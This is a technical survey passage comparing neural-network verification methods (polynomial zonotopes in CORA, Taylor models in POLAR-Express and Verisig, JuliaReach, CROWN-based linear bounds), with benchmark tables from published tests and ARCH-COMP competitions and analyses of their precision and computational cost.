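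On the two-neuron network tanh(x) − 2·tanh(x/2), fitted quadratics bound the output by ±0.036 for x in [−0.5, 0.5], compared with ±0.052 for an order-2 Taylor model. On [−2, 2], the quadratics give ±0.81 and the Taylor model gives ±3.33. The quadratics' results are close to CROWN's because, on an interval centred on 0, the symmetry of tanh makes the quadratic coefficient zero, so the fit is a straight line.

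### Errors that can still cancel

CORA adds each neuron's approximation error to the set as a new independent generator. A layer of 64 neurons therefore adds 64 generators, each affecting only one coordinate. Together they form a box, like the remainders of 64 Taylor models.

The two methods differ from the next layer on. Ordinary Taylor model arithmetic encloses the remainders in a new box, while CORA multiplies each generator by the signed weights. Suppose a neuron has an error of ±0.1 and feeds two neurons in the next layer, both with weight 1. If their activations have slopes 0.9 and 0.7 and the output subtracts one from the other, Taylor model arithmetic gives an error of ±0.16. CORA represents the two errors as 0.09β and 0.07β with the same β, so subtracting them leaves an error of ±0.02.

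POLAR's symbolic remainders would also give ±0.02 here, but they cover only the linear part of each activation. CORA keeps some of the nonlinear part as well. For example, the square of 0.5 + 0.3α + 0.1β is

0.25 + 0.3α + 0.09α² + 0.1β + 0.06αβ + 0.01β².

CORA replaces the product αβ with a new independent factor β₂, and β² with (1 + β₃)/2, since β² lies in [0, 1]. This loses the dependence of β₂ and β₃ on the original factors. However, all neurons in the layer use the same β₂ for the same product, so these terms can still cancel later.

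Kochdumper and colleagues compared the resulting sets on random networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of 50 neurons. Their plots show tighter sets for polynomial zonotopes than for ordinary zonotopes or the Taylor models of Verisig 2.0. They attribute the improvement to both the error generators and the better quadratics. But with one hidden layer and linear outputs, error generators can only cut the corners off the error box and cannot reduce its width in any coordinate, so any reduction in the sets' width must come from the quadratics.

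### How the generators multiply

Squaring a polynomial zonotope creates a term for every pair of generators. With h dependent and q independent generators, one quadratic layer produces

h + h(h + 1)/2 dependent generators and

q + hq + q(q + 1)/2 independent generators,

plus one independent generator per neuron for the new errors. Some of the dependent generators have identical exponents, and CORA can merge these without any loss. The table applies the formulas to the controller with 12 inputs and 64 neurons per layer, merging after every layer.

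| After | Dependent generators | Independent generators |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 12 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | 90 | 64 |
| Layer 2 | 1,819 | 7,968 |
| Layer 3 | 125,969 | 46 million |

The independent generators soon outnumber the dependent ones, and after the third layer they would take up about 24 gigabytes. The number of dependent generators grows more slowly. It matches the number of terms in a polynomial of degree 2 after the first layer, 4 after the second and 8 after the third.

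CORA therefore reduces the set after each layer. It keeps the largest generators and encloses the sum of the smallest ones in a set with one generator per dimension. This is called order reduction, where "order" means the number of generators per dimension, not the degree of a polynomial. A Taylor model program instead drops terms because of their degree, even if the terms are large.

Xie and Alanwar limited the independent generators to 128 on tanh classifiers with 200 neurons per layer, where every layer adds about 200 new generators. This reduced the part of the input plane they could certify by at most 1.3 percentage points, because the dropped generators were tiny. They also tried rotating the coordinates before enclosing the dropped generators, as QR preconditioning does, but this never helped because errors that start out parallel to the axes already fit a box exactly.

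Order reduction can also destroy useful cancellation among the dependent generators. In *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes*, Ladner and Althoff (2024) give the example

(2, 2) + α₁α₂⁴(1, 2) + α₁α₂²(−1, 3).

In the first coordinate, the two terms nearly cancel and leave a range of [1.75, 2.25]. Enclosing the set in an ordinary zonotope treats the terms as independent and gives [0, 4]. To avoid this, they replace α₂⁴ by α₂² plus an error of at most 1/4, which holds for all α₂ in [−1, 1]. This merges the two generators into α₁α₂²(0, 5) and adds an independent generator (0.25, 0.5). The first coordinate again has the exact range [1.75, 2.25], while the second widens slightly, from [−3, 7] to [−3.5, 7.5].

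### Choosing the degree neuron by neuron

Approximating the activation with a straight line creates no products, so it adds only the error generators. Kochdumper and colleagues recommend this as an alternative to order reduction in deep networks, but they leave open how to decide automatically which layers need quadratic approximations.

Ladner and Althoff (2023) automate this decision in *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis*, and also allow polynomials of higher degree. Their program measures how strongly each neuron influences the output, raises the degree for selected neurons, and repeats until it proves the property or reaches a maximum number of rounds. On a small network with one sigmoid layer, they show that the enclosure tightens as the degree rises from 1 to 5, and that at degree 5 it follows even a dent in the true output set.

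Higher-degree polynomials require much more computation. Evaluating a degree-d polynomial directly on a set with h generators can produce about hᵈ terms, or ten billion for h = 100 and d = 5. Ladner and Althoff keep the exponents sorted throughout so that the program can find and merge duplicate terms quickly. They report that their approach is up to a thousand times faster than a naive one. It also avoids splitting the input set. Splitting is particularly slow in a closed loop because the program must analyse the network again for every piece at every control step.

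They also store each approximation error as a dependent generator, so its squares and products with other terms can still cancel. The disadvantage is that this adds one polynomial variable per neuron. *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (2024) extends the method to networks that process graphs. It explains the enclosure using linear approximations and notes that higher-degree polynomials would give tighter enclosures.

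### CORA's results

The open-loop tests used ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. Kochdumper and colleagues approximated the ReLUs with quadratics in the first two layers and straight lines in the rest, and split the input box when a proof failed. On five selected problems, CORA took between 0.16 and 0.43 seconds, which is competitive with specialised tools. The fastest of these, nnenum, took between 0.05 and 0.41 seconds. The paper gives no comparable open-loop times for sigmoid or tanh networks.

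For closed loops, CORA treats the control inputs as extra state variables that stay constant during a control step. It encloses the solutions of the plant's differential equation with a method that also works on polynomial zonotopes. The table shows the running times, in seconds, that Kochdumper and colleagues list for CORA and POLAR.

| System | CORA, sigmoid | POLAR, sigmoid | CORA, tanh | POLAR, tanh |
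|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 23 | 8 | 25 |
| B2 | 1 | 10 | not proved | 3 |
| B3 | 3 | 37 | 3 | 38 |
| B4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| B5 | 2 | 25 | 2 | 31 |
| Cruise control | no such network | no such network | 2 | 312 |

CORA also verified the sigmoid and tanh versions of TORA in one second each. Kochdumper and colleagues conclude that CORA is significantly faster than all other tools on all but two benchmarks, and attribute this to the slower growth of its errors.

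The speed comparison is weaker than it looks. Kochdumper and colleagues copied the other tools' times from earlier papers, so the computers differ. They reasoned that each tool's developers had tuned its settings, but POLAR's published times did not use its best settings. With tuned settings, POLAR takes under five seconds on cruise control, which removes most of the apparent 156-fold advantage. Wang and colleagues, who developed POLAR-Express, also reported a soundness fault in CORA in their own tests.

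The choice of polynomial probably matters little on these benchmarks. Xie and Alanwar ran TORA, cruise control and the sigmoid version of B1 with degree-4 Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials inside otherwise identical polynomial zonotopes. The results agreed to eight digits at the published starting sets and differed only on much larger ones. On the sigmoid version of TORA, the Taylor version completed the run for starting sets up to 76 times the published width, and the Chebyshev version up to 102 times. Xie and Alanwar used a discrete-time approximation of the plant, so these results do not carry over directly to the continuous system.

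Xie and Alanwar also tested an image classifier with six hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons. They varied the brightness of a handwritten digit by up to 0.30 and its contrast by up to 30 per cent. Interval arithmetic could not certify any part of this range for any of 60 digits. For contrast alone, the Taylor version certified the whole range for 52 digits and the Chebyshev version for 58. The classifier has 784 inputs, but the test needs only two polynomial variables, one for brightness and one for contrast. Independent noise in every pixel would need 784 variables, and they say this would require a sparser representation.

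### Dependence on the initial state

Wang and colleagues say that polynomial zonotopes do not provide functional enclosures. Kochdumper and colleagues say that polynomial zonotopes preserve dependencies between the reachable set and the set of control inputs. These claims are compatible because they concern different relationships.

Kochdumper and colleagues describe a single control step. CORA computes the control inputs from the current states, so both sets contain the same factors, and it keeps these factors when it combines the sets. In the toy system where the controller outputs half the state, the state is α, the control is α/2, and their difference is α/2. This holds even if α does not refer to the initial state.

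A polynomial zonotope is defined only as a set of points, and its factors have no particular meaning. A program can make them represent the initial state by writing the initial box with one factor α for each state variable. Every network operation described above then remains valid for each fixed choice of the α's, because affine maps, quadratics, error generators and order reduction can enlarge the set of possible outputs for one input but never leave out the true output. Inserting the α's of one initial state therefore gives a zonotope that contains the network's output for that state, which makes the polynomial zonotope a functional enclosure.

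The program must track which factors sets share, so Ladner and Althoff distinguish two kinds of addition. Exact addition combines terms with the same factors, so α − α gives 0. The ordinary sum treats the two sets' factors as different and gives [−2, 2]. Enclosing a set in a new box with new factors also loses the link to the initial state, as shrink wrapping does in Verisig 2.0. Kochdumper and colleagues do not claim that CORA keeps this link through a whole closed-loop run, so the objection may well be right about CORA's final reachable sets, but it is too broad as a claim about polynomial zonotopes.

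Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) directly use such a link in *Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes*. An analog network computes with electrical currents, and small manufacturing differences change its weights. The researchers model every weight as a cubic polynomial in two properties of the transistors, plus a small error term. The two properties become dependent factors that all the weights share. In a plot of one first-layer neuron, the enclosure is a thin curved sheet above the plane of the two properties, so it bounds the neuron's output separately for each pair of values.

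The analysis took 3.4 seconds for one input to a convolutional network, compared with more than 23 hours for 1,000 circuit simulations. It enclosed 99.5 per cent of the simulated outputs and missed the rest because the model covers only variations within three standard deviations. However, the bounds were often too wide to be useful. CORA could verify only 28 per cent of the test images, although the network classified 93 per cent correctly without variations. The networks use ReLU, so the study shows how shared factors work but not how well CORA handles sigmoid or tanh.

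### JuliaReach: a different set for each part

JuliaReach analyzes the plant and the network with separate existing methods that need few changes, but it has to convert between Taylor models and zonotopes at every control step. Schilling and colleagues use structured zonotopes for this conversion. In n dimensions, a structured zonotope has n generators that can point in any direction and n that are parallel to the axes.

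To convert a Taylor model to a structured zonotope, the program keeps the linear terms as generators and encloses everything else in a box. Take the Taylor model

0.6x₁² − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 1.7

0.6x₂² + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 1.2,

with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1] and no remainder. The quadratic terms lie in [0, 0.6], which is 0.3 ± 0.3. The zonotope therefore has centre (2, 1.5), the generators (−0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.8) from the linear terms, and the generators (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3) from the box.

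Converting back is exact. The linear generators become linear terms again and the box becomes the remainder, which gives

2 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + [−0.3, 0.3]

1.5 + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ + [−0.3, 0.3].

Converting a Taylor model to a zonotope and back loses only the nonlinear terms, but doing this to the state at every control step would accumulate errors, so JuliaReach never converts the state back. It passes a zonotope copy of the state through the network, reduces the output to a structured zonotope, and converts that to a Taylor model of the control inputs. It then combines this Taylor model with the original one for the state, which still has all its nonlinear terms.

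This preserves the relationships among the state variables but not between the state and the control, because each control input gets a new variable of its own. In the toy system, the state is x and the control becomes v/2, where v is the new variable, so the next state appears to lie in [−3/2, 3/2], as with interval arithmetic. This loss of precision is smaller in a typical plant, where the control changes the state only a little before the network computes a new control. CORA avoids the loss because the state and the control share their factors.

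### JuliaReach's results

Schilling and colleagues tested JuliaReach on the 2021 problems from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for reachability tools, and it was the first tool to analyse all of them. The table gives running times in seconds. The CORA times come from Kochdumper and colleagues, who used a different computer.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | JuliaReach | Sherlock | CORA |
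|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 93 | 526 | 3 |
| TORA | 4 | 100, 100, 100 | 2,040 | 30 | 13 |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 25, 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 25, 25 | 4 | diverged | not tested |
| Airplane | 12 | 100, 100, 20 | 29 | diverged | 7 |

Sherlock approximates the whole network by a polynomial and has to repeat the analysis for each output, which explains its trouble with the double pendulum and the airplane. On the double pendulum, it diverged after seven control steps even when Schilling and colleagues cut each side of the starting set into 30,000 pieces. The comparison is imperfect because Sherlock requires a ReLU on the output layer, so Schilling and colleagues added one to the last four controllers in the table. The modified controllers no longer met the original specifications, so for these systems they compared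 only the computed sets and running times.

JuliaReach was slowest on two problems, the unicycle and TORA, where linear sets are too coarse. The unicycle must reach a small target region after ten seconds. Starting from the whole initial set, JuliaReach's bounds missed the target slightly in one of the four variables, so Schilling and colleagues split the set into 24 pieces, each of which took about four seconds. TORA needed much more splitting, which accounts for most of its 34 minutes.

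All these controllers use ReLU, so we can learn little from the results about sigmoid and tanh. JuliaReach's zonotope method also bounds those activations, with the same parallel lines as DeepPoly. On the two-neuron network with x in [−0.5, 0.5], it would give DeepPoly's bound of ±0.166, which is more than four times as wide as the bound from CORA's quadratics. Schilling and colleagues planned to study conversions for other kinds of sets, such as CORA's polynomial zonotopes, which they describe as being as expressive as Taylor models and well suited to conversion to and from zonotopes.

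## Taylor models against linear bound propagation in published tests

In 2023, Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express, the successor to POLAR, with six other methods for analysing closed-loop systems. One method, which used linear bounds for the network, solved only 2 of the 17 sigmoid and tanh problems, while POLAR-Express solved all 17. The linear method passed only the network's output range to the plant, which weakens this result as evidence against linear bounds. A newer tool that keeps the linear bounds as functions of the state has solved two of the problems the earlier linear method could not, in a few seconds each.

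### The POLAR-Express comparison

POLAR-Express handles ReLU better than POLAR and can process the neurons of a layer in parallel threads. Only the parallel processing applies to sigmoid and tanh. On a six-core processor, using 12 threads cut the time spent on the quadrotor's network from 809 to 317 seconds. On some of the small systems, managing the threads took more time than the parallel processing saved.

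In most of the tasks, a tool must determine whether a system reaches a target set from every starting state within a fixed number of control steps. The tool can prove this, disprove it, return "unknown" because its bounds are too wide, or crash. Wang and colleagues tuned every tool for every system so that the computed sets would be similar in size, then compared running times. When a tool could not settle a problem, they reported its result with the best settings they could find.

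The linear baseline combined α,β-CROWN with Flow*. α,β-CROWN adds branch and bound to α-CROWN, the version of CROWN with adjustable slopes. When its bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one. In the test, α,β-CROWN ran on a small graphics card.

The table gives times in seconds for the networks with sigmoid or tanh activations. A plain number means that the tool proved the property.

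| System | Network inputs | Hidden layers | POLAR-Express | Verisig 2.0 | CORA | JuliaReach | Linear baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 2 × 20, sigmoid | 0.9 | 27 | 6.7 | 17 | unknown, 507 |
| B1 | 2 | 2 × 20, tanh | 1.6 | 62 | 3.2 | 17 | unknown, 299 |
| B2 | 2 | 2 × 20, sigmoid | 0.5 | 6.5 | 1.1 | unknown, 19 | unknown, 135 |
| B2 | 2 | 2 × 20, tanh | 1.8 | unknown, 4.7 | crashed | unknown, 19 | unknown, 161 |
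| B3 | 2 | 2 × 20, sigmoid | 4.1 | 38 | 2.6 | 18 | unknown, 353 |
| B3 | 2 | 2 × 20, tanh | 4.0 | 32 | 2.4 | 18 | unknown, 425 |
| B4 | 3 | 2 × 20, sigmoid | disproved, 0.3 | disproved, 5.7 | disproved, 0.9 | disproved, 17 | disproved, 140 |
| B4 | 3 | 2 × 20, tanh | disproved, 0.3 | disproved, 4.6 | disproved, 0.9 | disproved, 17 | disproved, 161 |
| B5 | 3 | 3 × 100, sigmoid | disproved, 4.2 | disproved, 93 | unknown, 1.3 | unknown, 19 | unknown, 229 |
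| B5 | 3 | 3 × 100, tanh | 4.2 | 74 | 1.2 | unknown, 19 | unknown, 263 |
| TORA | 4 | 3 × 20, sigmoid | 0.5 | 24 | 2.7 | 20 | unknown, 218 |
| TORA | 4 | 3 × 20, tanh | 0.6 | 19 | 3.7 | 20 | unknown, 259 |
| Mountain Car | 2 | 2 × 16, sigmoid | 3.1 | 70 | no result | no result | unknown, 450 |
| Cruise control | 6 | 3 × 20, tanh | 2.8 | 1,980 | 3.7 | unknown, 30 | unknown, 1,806 |
| Spacecraft docking | 6 | 2 × 64, tanh | 46 | unknown, 3,331 | 34 | 37 | unknown, 3,120 |
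| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64, sigmoid | 8.6 | unknown, 1,272 | 1.9 | 20 | unknown, 583 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64, sigmoid | 529 | failed in step 1 | unsound, 2,219 | failed after 25 steps | failed after 3 steps |

Wang and colleagues also ran NNV, which settled none of the 17, and RINO, which settled 12. RINO encloses the solutions of the differential equation using Taylor series in time with interval coefficients.

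In the table, POLAR-Express was the fastest tool on 9 of the 17 problems, and either CORA or RINO was faster on the other 8. On attitude control, for example, CORA needed less than a quarter of POLAR-Express's time. The clearest advantage of POLAR-Express is that it never failed, and it was the only tool to complete the quadrotor problem with valid bounds. These results support a narrower claim than Wang and colleagues' conclusion that POLAR-Express is the most efficient and the tightest of the tools.

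### Why the linear baseline failed

At every control step, the baseline computes an interval for each control input and gives Flow* only this interval. CROWN's bounds are linear functions of the state, but the baseline discards them once it has the interval. Wang and colleagues chose this baseline to represent methods that track only ranges.

In the toy system where the controller outputs half the state, this makes the bounds grow at every step even though the true state shrinks. A tighter network verifier would not help, because the interval for the control is already exact.

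The long running times have the same cause. α,β-CROWN itself is fast, but Wang and colleagues explain that wide sets slow down the plant analysis in all later steps. The 583 seconds on attitude control therefore do not measure the computation linear bounds need. The baseline settled only the two versions of B4, where the target is unreachable and even loose sets are enough to prove it.

Wang and colleagues divide the tools into those that enclose only ranges and those that enclose each state as a function of the initial state. Only Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express are in the second group. The results fit this division poorly, because CORA and RINO are in the first group but settled about as many problems as Verisig 2.0. CORA settled 13 of the 16 problems it ran on, RINO 12 of 17, and Verisig 2.0 13 of 17. CORA's polynomial zonotopes link the state and the control through shared factors within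 each step, which seems to be enough for most of these problems.

### CORA's soundness and JuliaReach's times

Wang and colleagues found problems with CORA's results on two systems. On the quadrotor, CORA's sets did not contain the simulated trajectories, so they were not valid enclosures. On B5, both CORA's sets and its simulations differed from those of the other tools. Simulations do not depend on how a tool computes its bounds, so this discrepancy may come from a difference in how the system was modelled. Wang and colleagues do not identify a cause for either problem.

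JuliaReach's times in the table are also hard to interpret. By default, JuliaReach runs each analysis twice and reports only the second run's time. Wang and colleagues reported the first run's time instead, to treat all tools alike. Julia compiles code when a program first calls it, so a first run includes compilation. JuliaReach took between 17 and 20 seconds on nearly every small system, whatever the network or the plant, which suggests a large fixed overhead. Wang and colleagues found that memory allocation took most of the time. First-run times are fair for someone who verifies one system once, but they are a poor guide to how the method scales.

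The larger limitation is that the developers of POLAR-Express chose the settings for all the tools and knew their own tool best. A tool marked "unknown" might have succeeded with other settings.

### Linear bounds that stay symbolic

CROWN-Reach, from the group behind α,β-CROWN, avoids the baseline's main weakness by combining the network's linear bounds with the plant's Taylor models symbolically. Like the baseline, it uses CROWN or α-CROWN for the network and Flow* for the plant. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe it in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, on that year's competition for neural-network control systems. A paper detailing the algorithm is still in preparation.

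A simple way to make this connection is to turn the linear bounds into a Taylor model of order one. If L(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ U(x) for affine functions L and U, then

f(x) ∈ (L(x) + U(x))/2 + [−r, r], where r is the largest value of (U(x) − L(x))/2 on the box.

For example, the bounds 0.4x − 0.1 and 0.6x + 0.1 on [−1, 1] become the Taylor model 0.5x + [−0.2, 0.2]. The conversion loses some precision when the slopes differ. At x = −1 the two bounds meet and give the exact value, but the Taylor model still allows an error of ±0.2. Nothing is lost when the slopes are equal, which is one reason to choose parallel lines in CROWN, as DiffReach does.

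In the competition, each team tunes its own tool, and all tools run on the same 64-core server. The table lists times in seconds from the 2026 competition for four systems with smooth activations. The second column gives the width of the set of starting states in each variable whose starting value varies.

| System | Width of starting set | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, sigmoid | 0.02 to 0.03 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.15 |
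| Attitude control | 0.01 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 0.8 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 36 (position), 0.56 (velocity) | unknown | no result | unknown |

The TORA task has the same starting set, target and number of steps as in Wang and colleagues' tests. On this task, the linear baseline ended without an answer after 218 seconds, while CROWN-Reach proved the property in 7 seconds. On attitude control, the baseline ended without an answer after 583 seconds, and CROWN-Reach found a proof in 3.2 seconds. The hardware, software versions and settings also differed, but a faster computer cannot by itself change an "unknown" result to a proof. The baseline most likely failed because it discarded the linear functions.

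Linear bounds run into difficulty on the quadrotor, whose starting set is 80 times as wide as that of attitude control. CROWN-Reach verified it only after dividing the set into 1,024 boxes, which it analysed in parallel. POLAR-Express handled the whole set at once with order-4 Taylor models, in 529 seconds with 12 threads or 1,007 with one. If CROWN-Reach kept all 64 cores busy, it used about 62 hours of processor time, compared with 17 minutes for single-threaded POLAR-Express. The comparison is rough because the machines differ and because CROWN-Reach could have used a graphics processor, but its server's specification lists none.

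CORA is a better reference point because it ran on the same server. It verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds, about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, although CROWN-Reach was faster on attitude control. This pattern is expected because the error of a straight-line approximation grows with the square of a neuron's input range, so narrow sets leave little curvature to capture. JuliaReach, which uses linear sets in the network and gives every control input a new variable, could verify the quadrotor only for a starting set one hundredth as wide.

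CORA's fast quadrotor result deserves some caution because Sasaki and colleagues do not discuss the tool's earlier soundness problem. In *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, Holzinger and Ladner judged the results of all four competing tools repeatable, meaning that others can reproduce them with the same program. That does not rule out an error in the program.

No tool solved the docking problem. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear safety condition, which sets a speed limit that depends on the distance to the target. The size of the starting set probably matters too. CORA's computed set grew without limit, and JuliaReach succeeded when its developers halved the range of velocities. In the 2023 tests, where the positions varied by only 2 and the velocities were fixed, POLAR-Express, CORA and JuliaReach all succeeded on a smaller docking network.

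The competition has not tested POLAR-Express against CROWN-Reach. POLAR took part in 2022 (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022, *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*) but not in the following four years, and CROWN-Reach first appears in the 2024 report. The fourth tool in 2026, immrax, also uses CROWN and proved the TORA property in 0.04 seconds. But it assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so it analyses a different system. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) notes that this assumption changes the outcome on two problems.

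For systems that move in discrete time steps, linear bounds can cover the plant as well as the controller. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) treats the two as one function g(x) that maps the current state to the next, and applies linear bounds to g as a whole. In the toy system, g(x) = x − x/2, so the x terms combine before the program computes an interval. The tutorial's basic method still encloses the state in a box after each step, which brings back the wrapping effect.

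### The work for one network

CROWN computes its bounds backwards. To bound a neuron in layer 3, it starts with the neuron's weights on the outputs of layer 2. It replaces each of those outputs by the upper or lower line of its activation, depending on the sign of the weight, and multiplies by the weight matrix of layer 2. It then repeats this for layer 1, which leaves only the network's inputs.

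In a network with M hidden layers of N neurons, each backward step multiplies two N × N matrices, which takes N³ multiplications. Every layer needs its own backward pass, so there are about M²/2 such steps for the upper bounds and as many for the lower bounds. The number of inputs n affects only the last step of each pass, which takes N²n multiplications. With a Taylor model of order d, each layer takes about N² multiplications for each of the C(n + d, d) polynomial terms, plus those needed to multiply polynomials.

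The table applies these counts to a network with three layers of 64 neurons and three outputs, with dense polynomials and without symbolic remainders.

| Inputs | CROWN | Taylor model, order 2 | Taylor model, order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 million | 0.05 million | 0.17 million |
| 12 | 0.8 million | 0.8 million | 27 million |
| 784 | 14 million | 2.8 billion | 280 trillion |

With two inputs, Taylor models take less computation than CROWN because they use 15 polynomial terms per neuron rather than a row of 64 coefficients. With 12 inputs, an order-2 Taylor model and CROWN take about the same amount. With the 784 pixels of a small image, Taylor models take far too much computation to be practical unless nearly all their terms are zero.

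The number of multiplications in CROWN grows with the square of the depth M and the cube of the width N. In plain Taylor models, it grows linearly with depth and roughly with the square of the width. POLAR loses part of this advantage because its symbolic remainders also require about M²/2 products of N × N matrices. α-CROWN repeats CROWN's calculation as it adjusts the slopes. On the 12-input network, twenty rounds would take at least 16 million multiplications, about as many as an order-4 Taylor model.

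CROWN's main practical advantage, which these counts leave out, is that its work consists almost entirely of large matrix products. Graphics processors compute these very quickly, but they are poorly suited to full Taylor models.

Sasaki and colleagues note that none of the networks in the closed-loop tests has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs, and that verifiers can handle far larger networks in isolation. The repeated interaction between the network and the plant is often the harder part to verify. Most of the tools failed on CartPole, a pole balanced on a cart. Sasaki and colleagues suggest this may be because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds.

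Speed matters most in runtime verification, which checks a system while it operates and so has to keep up with its motion. *Case Study* (2024) applies POLAR-Express to this task. In Wang and colleagues' tests, POLAR-Express took half a second to analyse five seconds of TORA's motion, 8.6 seconds to analyse three seconds of attitude control, and 529 seconds to analyse five seconds of the quadrotor's motion. A smaller starting set would reduce these times, and sensors may make one possible during operation by narrowing down the current state.

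### Tightness on single networks

The direction of the calculation also affects how tight the bounds are. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* argues that order-1 Taylor models are often too loose for networks because they work forwards, so the calculation adds each layer's approximation errors without accounting for how later layers will combine them.

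CROWN works backward from the output, so it combines all the paths from a neuron to the output before bounding that neuron's error. If two paths have slopes 0.9 and −0.7, only 0.2 times the error remains. This cancellation is part of CROWN's basic method, but Taylor model tools had to add it, as POLAR did with symbolic remainders.

*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) compares CORA and α-CROWN with a new method on the same tanh networks, which have random weights and two outputs. The new method describes each tanh by quadratic inequalities relating its input and output, then bounds the network's output by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. CORA's bounds were 10.0 to 36.4 per cent wider than the new method's, and the gap generally grew with network size N. α-CROWN's results varied strongly with the architecture. At N = 64,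 its bounds were wider than the new method's in every case, by up to 26.6 per cent.

CORA and α-CROWN thus seem fairly close on these networks, with neither clearly ahead. CORA took at most 0.13 seconds per network on a CPU, while α-CROWN ran 20 rounds of optimisation on a GPU. The test does not cleanly compare polynomial degrees, because CORA can use either ordinary or polynomial zonotopes. Random weights may also behave differently from trained ones.

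Xie and Alanwar compare different degrees more directly, within one program. Their test uses softmax, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. Three classes have the scores 1.5, 0 and −1, and each score may change by up to r. The first class stays the most probable if r is below 0.75, half the gap between the two highest scores. The table shows the largest r for which each method can prove this.

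| Method | Largest proven r |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.456 |
| Taylor, degree 1 | 0.576 |
| Taylor, degree 4 | 0.610 |
| Taylor, degree 8 | 0.612 |
| Chebyshev, degree 1 | 0.614 |
| Chebyshev, degree 2 | 0.654 |
| Chebyshev, degree 4 | 0.622 |
| Chebyshev, degree 8 | 0.613 |

A straight line fitted to the whole interval did as well as a Taylor polynomial of degree 8. Higher degrees helped little because the program cuts every result back to total degree 3, and a polynomial with more terms loses more when it is cut. This tests the approximations but has no practical use as it stands, since comparing the scores directly would give the exact answer, 0.75.

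On random tanh layers of 16 neurons, the choice between Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials mattered more when the neurons' input ranges were wider. Taylor bounds were 1.02 times as wide as Chebyshev bounds when the inputs varied by ±0.5, 3.1 times as wide at ±2, and 45.7 times as wide at ±6. In networks of two to four layers, the ratio was about 1.3. In these networks, the Taylor bounds were 1.7 to 2.1 times as wide as the true output range, and the Chebyshev bounds were 1.4 to 1.6 times as wide. Xie and Alanwar did not limit each neuron to the exact range of its activation. Many tools do, and this would have narrowed the widest Taylor bounds.

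### Image classifiers

Published results on image classifiers are less useful for this comparison. Xie and Alanwar do not list CROWN among the methods in their tests on handwritten digits, so these tests cannot show whether CROWN would have certified more or less than the polynomials did.

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifying neural networks in isolation, tests different methods on the same classifiers. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), CORA entered nine benchmark sets, including the image sets cifar100 and tinyimagenet. CORA relies mainly on polynomial zonotopes, but to process many cases quickly, its GPU version passes batches of ordinary zonotopes, which are linear sets, through the network. CORA's results in the competition do not compare Taylor models with CROWN on sigmoid or tanh classifiers.

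The work counts show why such a test would be difficult if every pixel could vary independently. A fair comparison would have to use changes that depend on a few variables, such as brightness, contrast or rotation. Both methods can handle these, and the curvature in those few variables might be worth keeping.

### Better lines and smaller boxes

Linear bounds can be improved without polynomial terms by choosing better lines or splitting the input box. No single rule for choosing lines was best on all the trained networks that Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested. α-CROWN instead searches for good slopes for the whole network at once, but it still left a gap of up to 26.6 per cent on random tanh networks.

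Splitting the input box eventually tightens both kinds of bounds, but it tightens Taylor models faster. The error of a straight line shrinks with the square of the interval's width, while the error of an order-3 Taylor model shrinks with the fourth power once the interval is narrow enough. Reducing the error by a factor of 16 then takes four pieces per side with linear bounds and two with the Taylor model. With six uncertain variables, as in the quadrotor, that is 4,096 pieces for linear bounds and 64 for the Taylor model.

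An order-3 Taylor model of the 12-input network takes about 4.9 million multiplications, roughly six times as many as CROWN. By this estimate, it would need about a tenth of CROWN's total work for the same reduction in error. A graphics processor could easily reverse this result by analysing thousands of boxes at once. The estimate also ignores the plant and the errors inherited from earlier steps, which shrink more slowly.

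How the controller was trained can matter more than either choice. The 2026 competition included two controllers for a robot that has to avoid an obstacle, one with standard training and one trained on whole sets of states to make it more robust. Both use ReLU in the hidden layers and tanh at the output. CROWN-Reach needed 640 boxes and 135 seconds for the standard controller, but only 25 boxes and 22 seconds for the robust one. CORA took 412 seconds with repeated splitting for the standard controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one. JuliaReach could verify only the robust controller.
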